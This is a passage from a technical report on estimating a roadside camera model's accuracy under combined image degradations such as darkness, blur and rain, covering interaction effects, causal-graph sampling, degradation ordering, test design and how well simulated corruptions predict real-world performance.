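$$\max(0,\;p_L+p_B-1)\;\le\;c\;\le\;\min(p_L,\;p_B).$$

These are the Fréchet bounds. With shares of 0.45 and 0.30, the share of images with both degradations, $c$, can be anything from 0 to 0.30. If 80% of the images were dark and 30% blurred, at least 10% would be both. Because accuracy is a linear function of $c$, its limits occur at the smallest and largest possible values of $c$, shown in the first and last rows of the table.

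Independence is a poor guess when two degradations have a common cause, although assuming it requires no further data. If a camera lengthens its exposure at night, the true share of images that are both dark and blurred is probably nearer the upper bound. Testers can quickly estimate this share by counting such images. If labellers have recorded every degradation in each of 400 independent images, and a quarter of the images are both dark and blurred, the standard error of that share is 0.022. Multiplied by the interaction, this error adds only 0.004 to the uncertainty of the accuracy.

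If a second degradation never makes the model more accurate, model A's joint accuracy lies between 0 and 0.70, so its interaction lies between −0.55 and +0.15. At most 4% of images at the day site have both degradations, so the interaction can lower the estimate there by at most 0.022 or raise it by at most 0.006. The tester can calculate these limits before applying both degradations to any image. The limits at the night site are wider, at −0.165 and +0.045, so she should test the combination for that site.

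Measuring an interaction takes more images than measuring an accuracy, because the interaction is calculated from four measured accuracies, each with its own error. With a different set of 500 photographs for each of the four conditions, the standard error of model A's interaction is 0.036. That is small enough to establish an interaction of −0.20, but one of −0.05 could easily be due to chance.

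### Why the interaction can have either sign

Two degradations together can reduce accuracy by less than the sum of their separate effects, because a model can fail on an image only once. Model A already gets 30% of the dark images wrong. If these include every image that blur would make it get wrong, adding blur causes no further errors, the joint accuracy stays at 0.70, and the interaction is +0.15. Even unrelated failures give a slightly positive interaction. Blur leaves the model right on 0.80/0.95, or 84%, of the images it would otherwise get right. If the same fraction holds for the dark images it gets right, the joint accuracy is 0.589, a little above the additive 0.55.

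A negative interaction arises when the model needs only one of two cues and each degradation removes a different one. For example, the model may recognise a cyclist by either the colour of a jacket or the outline of the wheels. Darkness removes the colour and blur removes the outline, so the model can still recognise the cyclist under either degradation alone, but not under both.

*What Would Removing This Corruption Change?* (2026) reports an extreme case in which two degradations together did much less harm to a robot-control model, OpenVLA, than the sum of their separate effects. With both the lighting and the camera view altered, restoring only the lighting lowered the model's failure risk by an estimated 0.04, restoring only the view lowered it by 0.19, and restoring both lowered it by 0.86. The altered lighting alone therefore added 0.67 to the risk, and the altered view alone added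 0.82. Their sum, 1.49, exceeds the combined increase of 0.86 and is higher than any probability can be. For a second model, π0.5, the effects were mostly additive. *Modality Fault Lines* (2026), which corrupts different kinds of input to a model at once, found that the joint loss was smaller on average than the sum of the separate losses, by 0.9 to 22.6 percentage points depending on the combination. Both papers study tasks very different from classifying road users, so their results are useful mainly as a warning against assuming that combined degradations always do more harm than the sum of their separate effects.

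The closest match to the town's problem is a benchmark for unmanned ships. In *Enhancing the dependability of autonomous surface vehicles through robustness benchmarking*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added rain, drops on the lens, sun glare and occlusion to the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C. They also combined degradations into five fixed pairs that they consider common at sea, and a sixth "random" type that picks two degradations for each image. Both degradations in a pair always have the same severity level. A detector's score is its mAP on degraded images as a share of its mAP on clean images, averaged over the five severity levels. A predicted box counts as correct if its IoU with the true box is at least 50%.

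The table compares the detectors' measured scores on SeaShips, a collection of ship photographs, with the scores predicted by adding up the losses each degradation causes on its own. YOLOv8n is a small convolutional detector, and RT-DETR-R50 is a larger one based on a transformer.

| Pair | YOLOv8n, predicted | YOLOv8n, measured | RT-DETR-R50, predicted | RT-DETR-R50, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
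| Gaussian noise and contrast | 33.1 | 52.2 | 80.9 | 83.4 |
| Contrast and raindrops | 55.3 | 40.5 | 93.1 | 67.9 |
| Rain and fog | 73.2 | 74.6 | 74.9 | 73.6 |
| Frost and fog | 49.1 | 41.7 | 63.1 | 56.3 |
| Sun glare and motion blur | 93.8 | 92.3 | 93.2 | 88.7 |

Differences of a point or two between the combined loss and the sum of the separate losses may well be chance. Larger differences occur in both directions, even for YOLOv8n alone. Noise and low contrast do much less damage together than the sum of their separate effects, probably because they hide many of the same ships.

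Raindrops alone lowered YOLOv8n's score by 1.7% of its clean value and RT-DETR-R50's by 0.7%, so a tester who screened degradations one at a time would have excluded them. Added to low contrast, they lowered the scores by a further 16.5 and 25.9 points, respectively. The screening rule for choosing degradations, which multiplies a degradation's weight by the loss it causes alone, is safe only for images in which the degradation occurs alone. For other images, the tester has to allow for the worst interaction or test the degradations together.

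Wang and colleagues conclude that neither adding nor multiplying the separate effects of two degradations predicts their joint effect, and their figures support this. They didn't measure how often the pairs occur. Real pairs can also differ in severity, such as light rain in thick fog. Because mAP isn't an average over images, these interactions can't go directly into the formula for accuracy.

Training can also produce negative interactions. Mason, Sasaki and colleagues (2023), in *Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness*, trained classifiers on clean images and on images with one of six alterations: changed contrast, Gaussian blur, impulse noise, inverted colours, a quarter turn and a swirl. They then tested the classifiers on 160 combinations of two to six alterations, using handwritten characters, small photographs of objects, and faces. The classifiers were nearly as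 accurate on single alterations as on clean images. They were clearly less accurate on pairs, though still far better than chance. With five or six alterations, classifiers given ordinary training rarely beat chance.

Since the separate losses were almost nil, adding them predicts almost no loss for a pair, so nearly all of the shortfall comes from interaction between the two degradations. Lost information can't explain all of it, because inverting the colours and rotating the image are both perfectly reversible, yet no pair reached the clean accuracy under ordinary training. If a supplier has trained the model on simulated darkness and simulated blur separately, that training may raise the accuracy measured on each without doing much for images that are both dark and blurred.

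(A quarter turn and a swirl don't happen to roadside cameras, and six alterations at once are a stress test. The pairs are the relevant part.)

### Drawing severities from a causal graph

Test conditions that specify only whether two degradations occur together are crude, because their severities are also correlated. The darkest images have the longest exposures and so the longest smears. One way to reproduce this correlation is with a causal graph, in which each factor is a point and an arrow runs from a cause to its effect, such as from darkness to exposure time and from exposure time to blur. The tester first samples values for the factors without causes, then samples each other factor from a distribution that depends on the values of its direct causes. Each complete sample gives the severities for one test image.

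In *RobustCLEVR*, Drenkow and Unberath (2023) used this method to test models that learn without labels to divide a picture into its objects. They used computer-generated scenes of simple solids, 10,000 for each experiment. In some experiments, each degradation occurred alone, with its severity drawn independently. In others, the graph was a chain of clouds, blur, altered brightness (gamma), lens distortion, motion blur, defocus and noise, in that order. Each severity depended on the one before it, and an image from any point in the chain had all the degradations up to that point.

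The models' relative performance depended on the graph. On images with noise alone, the model SPAIR had a mean IoU of 72% and GNM had 58%. At the end of the chain, SPAIR had 37% and GNM had 45%. When mild severities were more common than strong ones, both models had a mean IoU of 47% at the end of the chain. SPAIR does poorly on images with altered brightness (25% when that is the only degradation, against GNM's 46%), and every image from the third link onwards has altered brightness.

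The differences between these figures reflect the severity of the degradations as well as their interaction. SPAIR scored 47% on clouds, blur and altered brightness together but 25% on altered brightness alone, which makes sense only if the brightness changes were milder in the chained images. Drenkow and Unberath don't claim that either graph describes a real camera. They also chose the degradations without regard to what each scene contains, though on a road both change with the time of day. Their result still shows that a ranking based on separate degradations can be wrong when the degradations are linked.

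Drenkow and colleagues went on to ask how much each factor contributes when others are present. They built ten simulated domains, each with its own graph:

1. They picked five of ten degradations at random and put an arrow between any two with a probability of one half.
2. For each of the 50,000 validation photographs of ImageNet, they drew the severities along the arrows, with 0 for absent and 1 or 2 for present.
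3. They applied the degradations in the order of the arrows.
4. To find the effect of one degradation, they set its severity to 0 in every image, then to 1, redrew the others according to the graph each time, and compared the model's accuracies.

The difference in the last step is the average causal effect,

$$\text{ACE} = \mathbb{E}[M \mid do(V=1)] - \mathbb{E}[M \mid do(V=0)],$$

where $M$ is 1 if the model is right and 0 if it's wrong, and $do$ means that the experimenter sets the severity $V$ instead of waiting for images in which it has that value.

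For ResNet50, impulse noise alone lowered accuracy by 29.1 percentage points. When other degradations were also present, the same increase in severity lowered it by 7.0 points in one domain and 12.4 in another. The loss from Gaussian noise fell from 16.7 points alone to 5.9 and 4.1. The losses were probably smaller because the other degradations had already spoiled many of the images, which is a positive interaction. But they also include the effects of any downstream changes that the noise causes, so they don't measure interaction alone. These results mean that a loss measured on a standard benchmark of single corruptions can be several times too large for images that are already poor.

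A town can't set the severities in the images its camera takes, as an experimenter can in a simulation. Drenkow and colleagues therefore also estimated the effects from the mixed images alone. They trained a random forest (an average of many decision trees) to predict from the severities whether the network would be right. For each image, they computed the forest's prediction with the factor being studied set to 1 and to 0, keeping fixed the other factors that could distort the comparison, and averaged the differences. Over all ten domains, the estimates were off by 0.76 to 0.91 points on average for the three networks they tested. This is accurate enough to find the worst factors, though the average effect was only about 5 points.

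The method uses the graph to decide which factors to hold fixed, so they also tested it with wrong graphs. With four arrows missing, the average error grew by at most 0.44 points. Adding four extra arrows increased it by at most 0.04 points, perhaps because this mostly made the method adjust for something it could have ignored. Leaving out a factor altogether would be a harder test, which they didn't try here. They assume that a camera expert can name the important factors.

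On scenes rendered from a graph of the exposure triangle, GNM and SPAIR had almost the same average score (57.8% and 57.5%), but a change in lighting moved GNM's score by 12.7 points and SPAIR's by 3.1. Two models with similar average scores under one mix of conditions can therefore score differently when the mix changes.

All of this evidence comes from simulations. Drenkow and colleagues wanted real photographs with their capture settings, but public collections often leave out difficult images and strip the settings from the files, partly for privacy. If the town's camera stores these settings, the tester can run the same analysis once people have labelled some of the images. She doesn't need this analysis to estimate accuracy, which requires only the joint frequencies and the accuracies. The causal effects would help the town decide whether to add a street lamp or shorten the exposure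 limit.

### The order in which to apply them

Adding blur and noise to a photograph in a different order produces a different image. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 30 grey levels and the blur replaces each pixel with the average of nine pixels. If the noise is added first, the blur averages nine independent errors and reduces the standard deviation to 10, whereas noise added after the blur stays at 30. In a real camera, blur arises while light is falling on the sensor and most of the noise arises at the sensor or later, so a simulation should normally apply blur before noise.

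The order of the steps also matters when simulating low light. The random variation in the number of photons that reach a pixel grows with the square root of that number, so cutting the light to a thirty-second (five stops) lowers the ratio of signal to this noise by a factor of about 5.7. If the tester adds noise suited to daylight and then darkens the image, signal and noise shrink together and the ratio doesn't change. She has to darken the image first and then add the noise expected at that light level.

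It is safest to apply simulated degradations in the order they affect a real image: weather, then optics and motion, then the sensor, then processing and compression. *CoRE-UIR* (2026), a study of restoring aerial and satellite images, applies fog, rain or dust first and motion blur or low light second, because this matches how degradations build up in an imaging pipeline better than blending the separate effects pixel by pixel. A tester who draws severities from a causal graph may need a separate rule for the order, since the graph's arrows show which severity depends on which, and those dependencies don't have to match the order in which the degradations affect the image.

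Applying the same degradations in a different order can represent a different event in the world. In an example from Mason and colleagues, shrinking an object and then blurring the picture corresponds to moving the object away from a viewer with poor eyesight, while blurring first corresponds to an object that is itself blurry. At the roadside, a smeared lens blurs near and distant cyclists by the same number of pixels, so the tester should set the cyclist's size before applying the blur.

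### Choosing which combinations to test

Six degradations that are each present or absent have 64 combinations. If each can be present at five severities, there are 46,656. If the order can also vary, all six together can be applied in 720 orders for each choice of severities. Mason and colleagues tested all 30 ordered pairs of their six alterations but only a sample of the longer sequences, balanced so that each set of alterations was tested in the same number of orders. Applying degradations in the order the camera introduces them removes the need to test different orders.

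If the camera is already running, the tester may not need to list combinations. For each of her clean photographs, she can draw a random image from the log, work out its severities from the exposure time, the gain and the weather records, and apply them all to the photograph. The share of correct answers is then the deployment-weighted estimate, because each combination appears about as often in the test as in the log. With 2,000 different photographs and an accuracy of 0.74, the standard error is 0.010. However, a combination found in one logged image in 500 gets only about four test images, too few to report an accuracy for it.

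Without a log, she can draw the sets from a causal graph. For the roadside camera, she might start with the date, hour and weather, and derive the darkness from them. She would then apply the camera's rules to get the exposure time and gain, draw a vehicle speed, and multiply it by the exposure time to get the length of the smear. This method takes more knowledge than the others, but it still works when something changes. If the town lowers the exposure limit, she changes one rule, and the simulated blur and noise change accordingly.

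A copula is a compromise for a tester who knows how often each degradation occurs but has only a rough idea of how strongly they go together. With the most common kind, the tester draws two normally distributed numbers with a chosen correlation, converts each to its percentile, and looks up the severity at that percentile in the corresponding degradation's distribution. This keeps the frequency of each degradation exactly as measured. With 45% of images dark, 30% blurred and a correlation of 0.5, about 21% of images are both, and model A's accuracy is 0.751. Trying several correlations shows how much the accuracy estimate depends on the guess. A single correlation can't reproduce every pattern, though. For example, as the light dims, blur stops increasing once the exposure time reaches its limit, while noise keeps getting worse.

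Software testers often use a pairwise covering design, which makes sure that every pair of settings occurs in at least one test. Four degradations at three levels have 81 combinations, but nine tests are enough to cover all the pairs:

| Test | Darkness | Motion blur | Rain | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | none | none | none |
| 2 | none | mild | mild | strong |
| 3 | none | strong | strong | mild |
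| 4 | mild | none | mild | mild |
| 5 | mild | mild | strong | none |
| 6 | mild | strong | none | strong |
| 7 | strong | none | strong | strong |
| 8 | strong | mild | none | mild |
| 9 | strong | strong | mild | none |

The nine tests can reveal unexpected interactions, such as that between raindrops and low contrast, but they give a poor estimate of accuracy because a third of them use strong darkness, regardless of how common it is where the camera is deployed. The results also can't separate the interactions. Strong darkness and strong blur occur together only in test 9, which also has mild rain, so a poor result there could come from the pair or from the rain. The tester would then have to test the pair without rain.

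If an evaluator assumes that interactions among three or more degradations are negligible, she can measure the clean accuracy, the loss from each degradation alone and the interaction between each pair, then calculate the accuracy for every other combination. For six degradations at one severity each, this takes 22 conditions instead of 64. The assumption adds little error if few deployment images have three or more degradations at once, which may not be true of images taken on a wet winter evening.

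A tester might also merge similar degradations before combining them. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, 2021) measures one kind of similarity by training three copies of a network: one on clean images only, one with the first degradation added and one with the second. The score is 0 if training on either degradation doesn't help against the other, and 1 if it helps as much as training on the other degradation itself. The noises in ImageNet-C overlap strongly by this measure, while masking the border of an image overlaps with none of the benchmark's 15 corruptions. The score describes how robustness carries over from one degradation to another, which is a third meaning of "correlated". It doesn't measure how often degradations occur together. Darkness and blur, for example, can coincide every night whether or not they overlap. A high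 score is a reason to try merging two degradations, but the tester should check on a few combinations that the accuracies agree.

### Frames from the same clip

Degradations also persist over time, so the nearly identical frames of a video clip contain much less information than the same number of separate images, by an amount the tester can calculate.

Suppose she has $n$ clips of $m$ frames each, every result has variance $\sigma^2$, and any two results from the same clip have correlation $\rho$. The $m$ results in a clip contribute $m\sigma^2$ to the variance of their sum, and the $m(m-1)$ ordered pairs contribute $m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2$. Dividing by $m^2$ for the clip's average and by $n$ for the number of clips gives

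$$\text{Var}(\hat A) = \frac{\sigma^2}{nm}\,\big[1+(m-1)\rho\big], \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nm}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

For 200 clips of 30 frames each and a within-clip correlation of 0.5, the term in square brackets, which survey statisticians call the design effect, is 15.5. The 6,000 frames therefore give about the same precision as 387 independent frames. At an accuracy of 0.74, the standard error is 0.022, whereas treating all the frames as independent would give 0.006.

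Taking more than five frames from each clip adds little. Five frames from each of the 200 clips are already worth 333 independent frames, and no number of frames from those clips can be worth more than 200/0.5 = 400. If she can label 6,000 frames, she should take five from each of 1,200 clips, which are worth 2,000 independent frames.

She can estimate the correlation from the clips themselves. If the accuracies of single clips have variance $v$, then

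$$\rho = \frac{m\,v/\sigma^2-1}{m-1}, \qquad \sigma^2 = A(1-A).$$

She has to use the within-clip correlation of the quantity she is measuring. Rain and darkness barely change within a clip, so when she counts how often they coincide, the correlation is close to 1 and the 6,000 frames provide little more information than 200 independent frames would. Clips from the same night also share the same weather, so ten nights of recordings may provide only about ten independent observations of how often rain falls after dark.

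## Whether simulated degradations predict accuracy on real ones

The tester has measured accuracy only on simulated darkness, blur and rain, but the degradations in the camera's images will be real. The simulation term of the total error, $\sum_k v_k(a_k-r_k)$, is the sum of the differences between the simulated accuracy $a_k$ and the real accuracy $r_k$, weighted by $v_k$.

Researchers may call a simulation realistic because its images look like real ones, because tests on it rank models correctly, or because a model is as accurate on the simulated images as on real ones. Only equal accuracy validates a deployment-weighted estimate, because the simulation term consists entirely of differences in accuracy. That term can be almost any size even when the images look real and the rankings are correct.

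### How a perfect correlation can hide a ten-point error

Studies of ranking usually test many models on both kinds of image and report the Pearson correlation between the two sets of scores. The correlation is 1 whenever the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, and it doesn't matter which line. In this invented example, two more models join the town's candidates:

| Model | Simulated low light | Real low light | Error |
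|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| D | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

Every simulated accuracy is 10 points too high, even though the correlation is 1 and the ranking is perfect. At the night site, where low light has a weight of 0.45, this makes each estimate 0.045 too high. Model A's true accuracy there would be 0.775 rather than the estimated 0.820, and model B's would be 0.810 rather than 0.855. If the town required 0.80, the tester would approve both models, although only B would meet the requirement.

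Even when simulated and real accuracy correlate perfectly under one condition, choosing a model by its simulated accuracy can give the wrong choice overall. Suppose real darkness shrinks every difference between models to a tenth of its simulated size. The points still lie on a straight line, but model B's lead on dark images is now 0.01 instead of 0.10. Model A's better accuracy on clean images outweighs that lead, so A is more accurate overall at the night site, by 0.0055.

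In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 78 ordinary ImageNet models on ImageNetV2, a second set of photographs made by repeating the original collection procedure. Accuracy on the old set predicted accuracy on the new one almost exactly, with a squared correlation that rounds to 1.00 after they rescaled the axes, but all 78 models were less accurate on the new set. Both sets contain real photographs, so simulation did not cause this gap.

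### Whether simulated images look real

In *RoboDepth*, Kong, Xie and colleagues (2023) used 18 simulated degradations to test models that estimate distances from a single photograph. To check the simulations, they assumed that adding realistic fog to clear images should produce about the same distribution of pixel values as real fog. They compared simulated and real images from driving datasets whose clear and degraded images came from the same type of camera and the same places, because a different lens or city could also change the pixel values.

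*Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2024) repeats the check for RoboBEV, a benchmark of models that turn a car's camera images into a view from above. It reports that the histograms of simulated and real images follow similar trends, but this is a judgement by eye. One of the reference datasets, Foggy-Cityscapes, is also a poor standard for real fog because its fog is synthetic, as *AegisBench* notes.

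A histogram records how many pixels have each value but not where they are. If someone shuffled all the pixels of a photograph, the histogram would stay the same and the cyclist would disappear. Xie and colleagues came across a milder case of this themselves. Their simulated motion blur barely changed the histogram, but it lowered the score of one detector, BEVFormer, from 0.517 to 0.270. (The score combines average precision with errors in position, size, direction and speed.)

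Xie and colleagues also ran a more demanding check, reasoning that if simulated degradations resemble real ones, training on them should help with real ones. They trained the detector FCOS3D on daytime images and tested it on real night images, where it scored 0.085, compared with 0.387 by day. Adding simulated degradations to the training images raised the night score to 0.125. They emphasise that this is a 45.8% improvement, but it closes only 13% of the gap between day and night. For a detector trained on dry days and tested in rain, adding simulated degradations closed about 15% of the gap. The simulated images probably have something in common with real darkness and rain, but unrealistic degradations might have helped too, since almost any added variety can make a model less dependent on perfect images.

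Comparing a model's internal activations on different images suits the tester's purpose better than comparing the images' pixels. In *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020) recorded the mean and variance of the activations in each layer of a ResNet-50 on clean images and on images from ImageNet-C. The further apart these statistics were, the more errors the network made. Within one type of degradation, a straight line fitted to the results predicted accuracy to within one or two percentage points. When they used a line fitted to a different degradation of the same family, such as another kind of blur, the prediction was off by 5 to 15 points, usually with a systematic offset.

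The tester could compute such statistics for simulated and real dark images without labelling them. A large difference would be a good reason to distrust the simulation. A small difference wouldn't establish that the model's accuracy is similar on both, because the predictions were far off between two degradations of the same family.

### Whether simulated tests rank models correctly

Comparisons of rankings have to deal with a complication: a better model tends to do better on everything. Two tests can therefore agree on the order of the models even if they have nothing else in common. Taori and colleagues tried to remove this effect. They fitted a curve $\beta$ that predicts a model's accuracy on a new test set from its accuracy on the standard one, and defined effective robustness as what is left over:

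$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f)).$$

Here $\text{acc}_1$ is the accuracy of model $f$ on the standard set and $\text{acc}_2$ is its accuracy on the new one. Among models with special training or extra data, effective robustness to simulated corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. Training a model to handle noise and blur evidently did little to improve its accuracy on a new set of ordinary photographs.

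This result is weaker evidence about the roadside camera than it may seem. ImageNetV2 differs from ImageNet in how people selected the photographs. It isn't darker or foggier, so there was no particular reason to expect simulated fog to predict accuracy on it. The town also doesn't need robustness for its own sake. In an example from Taori and colleagues, one model's accuracy falls from 0.80 to 0.75 on the new set and another's falls from 0.90 to 0.76. The first model is more robust because its accuracy falls less, but a buyer who will face the new images should take the second because it is more accurate on them.

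Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, tested which selections of simulated degradations best predict accuracy losses under real shifts. They grouped 40 degradations into six categories by how much training on one helps against another, then randomly assembled thousands of small benchmarks. For each benchmark, they correlated the accuracy losses of 21 models with the same models' losses on five sets of unusual images, including ImageNetV2, sketches and artworks. The average correlation was 0.668 for benchmarks with three degradations from each of two categories, 0.716 with one from each of the six, and 0.748 with three from each of the six. Among benchmarks of 12 degradations, balanced selections averaged 0.740, while those with many more degradations from some categories than others averaged 0.680.

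On ImageNetV2 alone, the benchmarks of Laugros and colleagues had average correlations between 0.69 and 0.79, far above the 0.24 that Taori and colleagues found. Much of the difference is probably because Laugros and colleagues used the plain loss of accuracy, without subtracting the trend. They also tested different models. Their advice to cover many categories evenly suits someone who doesn't know what a model will encounter. The town's tester knows this, so she shouldn't add colour distortions to her test just because they improve the prediction of accuracy on sketches.

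Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, made a comparison much closer to the town's problem. They took models that assign a class to every pixel of a street scene and that had been trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street images from cities in and around Germany in ordinary weather. They tested these models on Cityscapes images with the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C at severity 3, and on ACDC, a set of real street images taken at night and in fog, rain and snow. The correlations between the mean IoU scores were:

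| Simulated test | Real test | Correlation | Squared correlation | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | ACDC as a whole | 0.759 | 0.58 | 77% |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 | 0.75 | 83% |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 | 0.46 | 74% |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 | 0.12 | 61% |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 | 0.07 | 59% |

The last two columns aren't from the study. The squared correlation is the share of the variation in real scores that a linear fit on the simulated scores explains. The final column is the chance that two randomly chosen models come in the same order in both tests, compared with 50% for random guessing. If the scores are jointly normal with correlation $r$, this chance is $\tfrac12 + \arcsin(r)/\pi$.

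Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that simulated corruptions are a reliable proxy for relative comparisons, and that researchers don't need to collect real degraded images. This is generous for the average over all corruptions, which would put about one in four pairs of models in the wrong order. The conclusion doesn't hold at all for fog or night, as they partly acknowledge when they write that the corruptions are "not universally reliable across all corruption types". It also doesn't cover rain, one of the town's conditions, because ImageNet-C has no rain to compare with ACDC's.

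Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that simulated frost may predict real fog better than simulated fog does because the models respond similarly to simulated frost and real fog. But they compared raw scores without subtracting a trend, so part of every correlation in the table may come from some models being better overall. The difference between frost and fog could also be partly due to chance. The study lists 26 combinations of architecture and backbone trained on Cityscapes. If these were 26 independent models, the correlation of 0.349 for simulated fog would have a 95% interval from about −0.04 to 0.65, which overlaps the interval for simulated frost, 0.40 to 0.84.

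The figure for night is also weaker evidence against simulation than it looks, because ImageNet-C's brightness corruption makes images lighter, not darker. The low correlation shows that accuracy on overexposed images is a poor predictor of accuracy at night. It doesn't show how well a proper simulation of low light would predict it.

Snow had the highest correlation in the table, even though the simulated snow looked different from real snow to human observers. This result, along with the motion blur that hardly changed the histogram, suggests that the appearance of a simulated degradation is a poor predictor of how it will affect models.

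A tester who has simulated and real scores for several models should also check how well the models' accuracy on clean images predicts their ranking on real degradations. If it predicts that ranking as well as the simulated scores do, the simulated test hasn't helped the tester choose between models.

### Whether the accuracies are equal

Testing whether a model is equally accurate on simulated and real images of the same condition requires similar scenes and comparable severity. The study of Cityscapes and ACDC doesn't meet the severity requirement. Agnihotri and colleagues used severity 3 because earlier work had found level 1 too weak and level 5 too strong for such models. Nobody matched that level to the density of the fog in ACDC, so any agreement between the scores would have been partly luck.

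*AegisBench*, the benchmark for search-and-rescue drones, compares detection rates in simulated darkness and real night images. It simulates darkness at three levels, with 1.60, 2.94 and 4.47 stops less light. At the darkest level, all three detectors found none of the 337 people in one dataset or the 1,097 in another. As a check, *AegisBench* also tested one of these detectors, a YOLOv11 network that found 89% of the people in clear images, on 300 real night images from another drone dataset, VisDrone. The network found 2 of 759 people, a recall of 0.003.

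The simulated recall of 0.000 and the real recall of 0.003 are almost the same, but this proves little because recall can't fall any further once a simulation is dark enough for the detector to fail completely. The same detector's simulated recall at 2.94 stops was 0.007, which is also compatible with the real result of 2 finds out of 759. The real images could correspond to the middle level, the darkest one or something darker. *AegisBench* didn't fit its levels to real events and doesn't claim that they correspond.

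The scenes also differ. The detector was trained on staged rescue scenes, while VisDrone's night images show lit city streets with pedestrians of different sizes. It might have missed many of these people in daylight too. A daytime test on VisDrone would help separate the effect of darkness from that of unfamiliar scenery, and *AegisBench* names this as the first check to add.

In a further experiment, training the detector on images with the two milder levels of simulated darkness raised its recall on the darkest level from zero to 0.188. At that rate it would have found about 143 of the 759 people in the real night images, but it found 4. Simulated and real recall had agreed only while both were near zero. Unfamiliar scenery could again explain part of the difference, but the gain on simulated images didn't carry over to these real images.

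If a town buys its model from a supplier who trained it with the same simulator that the tester uses, the measured accuracy in low light may be high because the model has learned patterns specific to that simulator. The tester should ask which simulated degradations the supplier used, and test with a different simulator if possible.

### Wrong physics

A simulation can leave out part of what happens in the world, or get it wrong. ImageNet-C's fog, for example, ignores distance. The smoke and dust simulations in *AegisBench* are another example. Both use the same scattering formula, and at the highest severity they have nearly the same average contrast (0.0475 and 0.0489) and optical depth (1.39 and 1.43). Yet on one of the datasets, the YOLOv11 detector found 39% of the people in smoke and only 6% in dust. Detection was worse in dust than in smoke in all 18 comparisons across detectors, datasets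 and severities.

The two simulations differ in the colour of the haze, how patchy it is, and the grain that the dust adds near the lens. *AegisBench* hasn't tested which of these causes the difference in recall. If details like these can change recall by 0.33, a fog simulation with the right density but the wrong colour or texture could give the town an accuracy estimate that is far off.

Darkening a daytime photograph doesn't reproduce a street at night, because the light in the photograph still comes from the sky. The low-light model in *AegisBench* scales the light at the sensor, shifts the colours towards blue as at twilight, and adds noise. The result is a reasonable imitation of dusk over open country, but it lacks the glare from headlights, the bright patches under street lamps with dark gaps between them, and the cyclist who may be visible only by his reflectors.

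Without real images, the tester can still measure how much her model's accuracy depends on the physics of the simulation. She can vary one property at a time, such as the noise or the colour of the light, while keeping the average brightness the same. If model A's low-light accuracy is 0.70 in one plausible version and 0.62 in another, its estimated accuracy at the night site changes by 0.036, about as much as the difference between models A and B. Agreement between the versions would be less informative, since they could all omit something found in real night images, such as headlights.

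### A different processing pipeline

Even a perfect simulation of a street scene can give the wrong accuracy if the test images are processed differently from the images in deployment. The deployed camera may smooth away noise, sharpen edges and compress the image before the model receives it. If the tester adds noise to a finished photograph, the model gets noise that the camera would have removed, and the image lacks the smearing that noise removal causes.

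Image size can have a similar effect. *AegisBench* makes the length of its motion blur proportional to the size of the image. At the highest severity, the blur was 100 pixels long on images 4,000 pixels wide and 16 pixels long on images 640 pixels wide. Most people in both datasets measured between 32 and 96 pixels, so the longer blur could make them unrecognizable. The detectors found at most 0.3% of the people in the large images and between 33% and 48% in the small ones. The tester should therefore set the blur relative to the size of the road users, then shrink or crop the images exactly as the deployed software does.

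The route also matters because some models adapt during use. Many image networks contain batch normalization, which rescales the signals in each layer by their mean and variance. Normally the network keeps using the values it learned in training. Schneider and colleagues let it update them from the images it was processing, without any labels. For a batch of $n$ images they used

$$\bar\mu = \frac{N}{N+n}\,\mu_s + \frac{n}{N+n}\,\mu_t ,$$

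where $\mu_s$ is the mean from training, $\mu_t$ is the mean in the current batch, and $N$ sets how much the training value counts. They treated the variance in the same way. A dark batch shifts the signals in a layer, and the new values shift them back towards the range that later layers expect.

A ResNet-50 without adaptation classified 39.2% of the images in ImageNet-C correctly. It reached 48.6% when it adapted using batches of eight images with the same degradation and severity, and 50.7% when it used statistics from all 50,000 images of a condition. The network's weights and the test images were the same each time, so an adapting model's accuracy under a condition also depends on which other images it processes at the same time. If adaptation raised model A's low-light accuracy by the 9.4 points gained here with batches of eight, its estimated accuracy at the night site would rise by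 0.042.

The tester therefore has to give an adapting model images in the order the camera would. If she shuffles clean, dark and rainy images together, the batch statistics will suit none of these conditions. Batches of different photographs taken in the same darkness may overestimate the model's accuracy, because eight successive frames from the roadside camera may all show the same van, and the statistics would then reflect the van as well as the darkness. The safest test is a sequence with the same changes of condition and as much repetition as the camera's own recordings.

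This is less of a concern for some newer models. Schneider and colleagues found that the benefit disappeared in networks first trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images. Adaptation changed the mean corruption error of one such network from 51.7% to 51.6%, and raised that of a larger one from 45.7% to 47.3%. Many transformers don't use batch normalization. But a supplier can build in other forms of adaptation, so the tester should ask whether the model adapts in any way while it runs.

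### Content that changes with the condition

The mix of road users on a street differs between day and night. Suppose that model A's accuracy in low light is 0.50 on motorcycles and 0.7222 on everything else, and that 10% of the test images show motorcycles. Its average accuracy in low light is then 0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.7222 = 0.70, the figure used earlier. If 30% of the images taken at night show motorcycles, the average becomes 0.30 × 0.50 + 0.70 × 0.7222 = 0.656. The model's accuracy on each kind of road user hasn't changed, but the estimate of its accuracy at the night site is 0.020 too high.

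In this simple case the tester can correct the error by weighting classes within each condition. If $m_{j|k}$ is the share of class $j$ among the real images of condition $k$, and $a_{kj}$ is the accuracy on simulated images of that class and condition, she replaces $a_k$ with

$$a_k' = \sum_j m_{j|k}\,a_{kj}.$$

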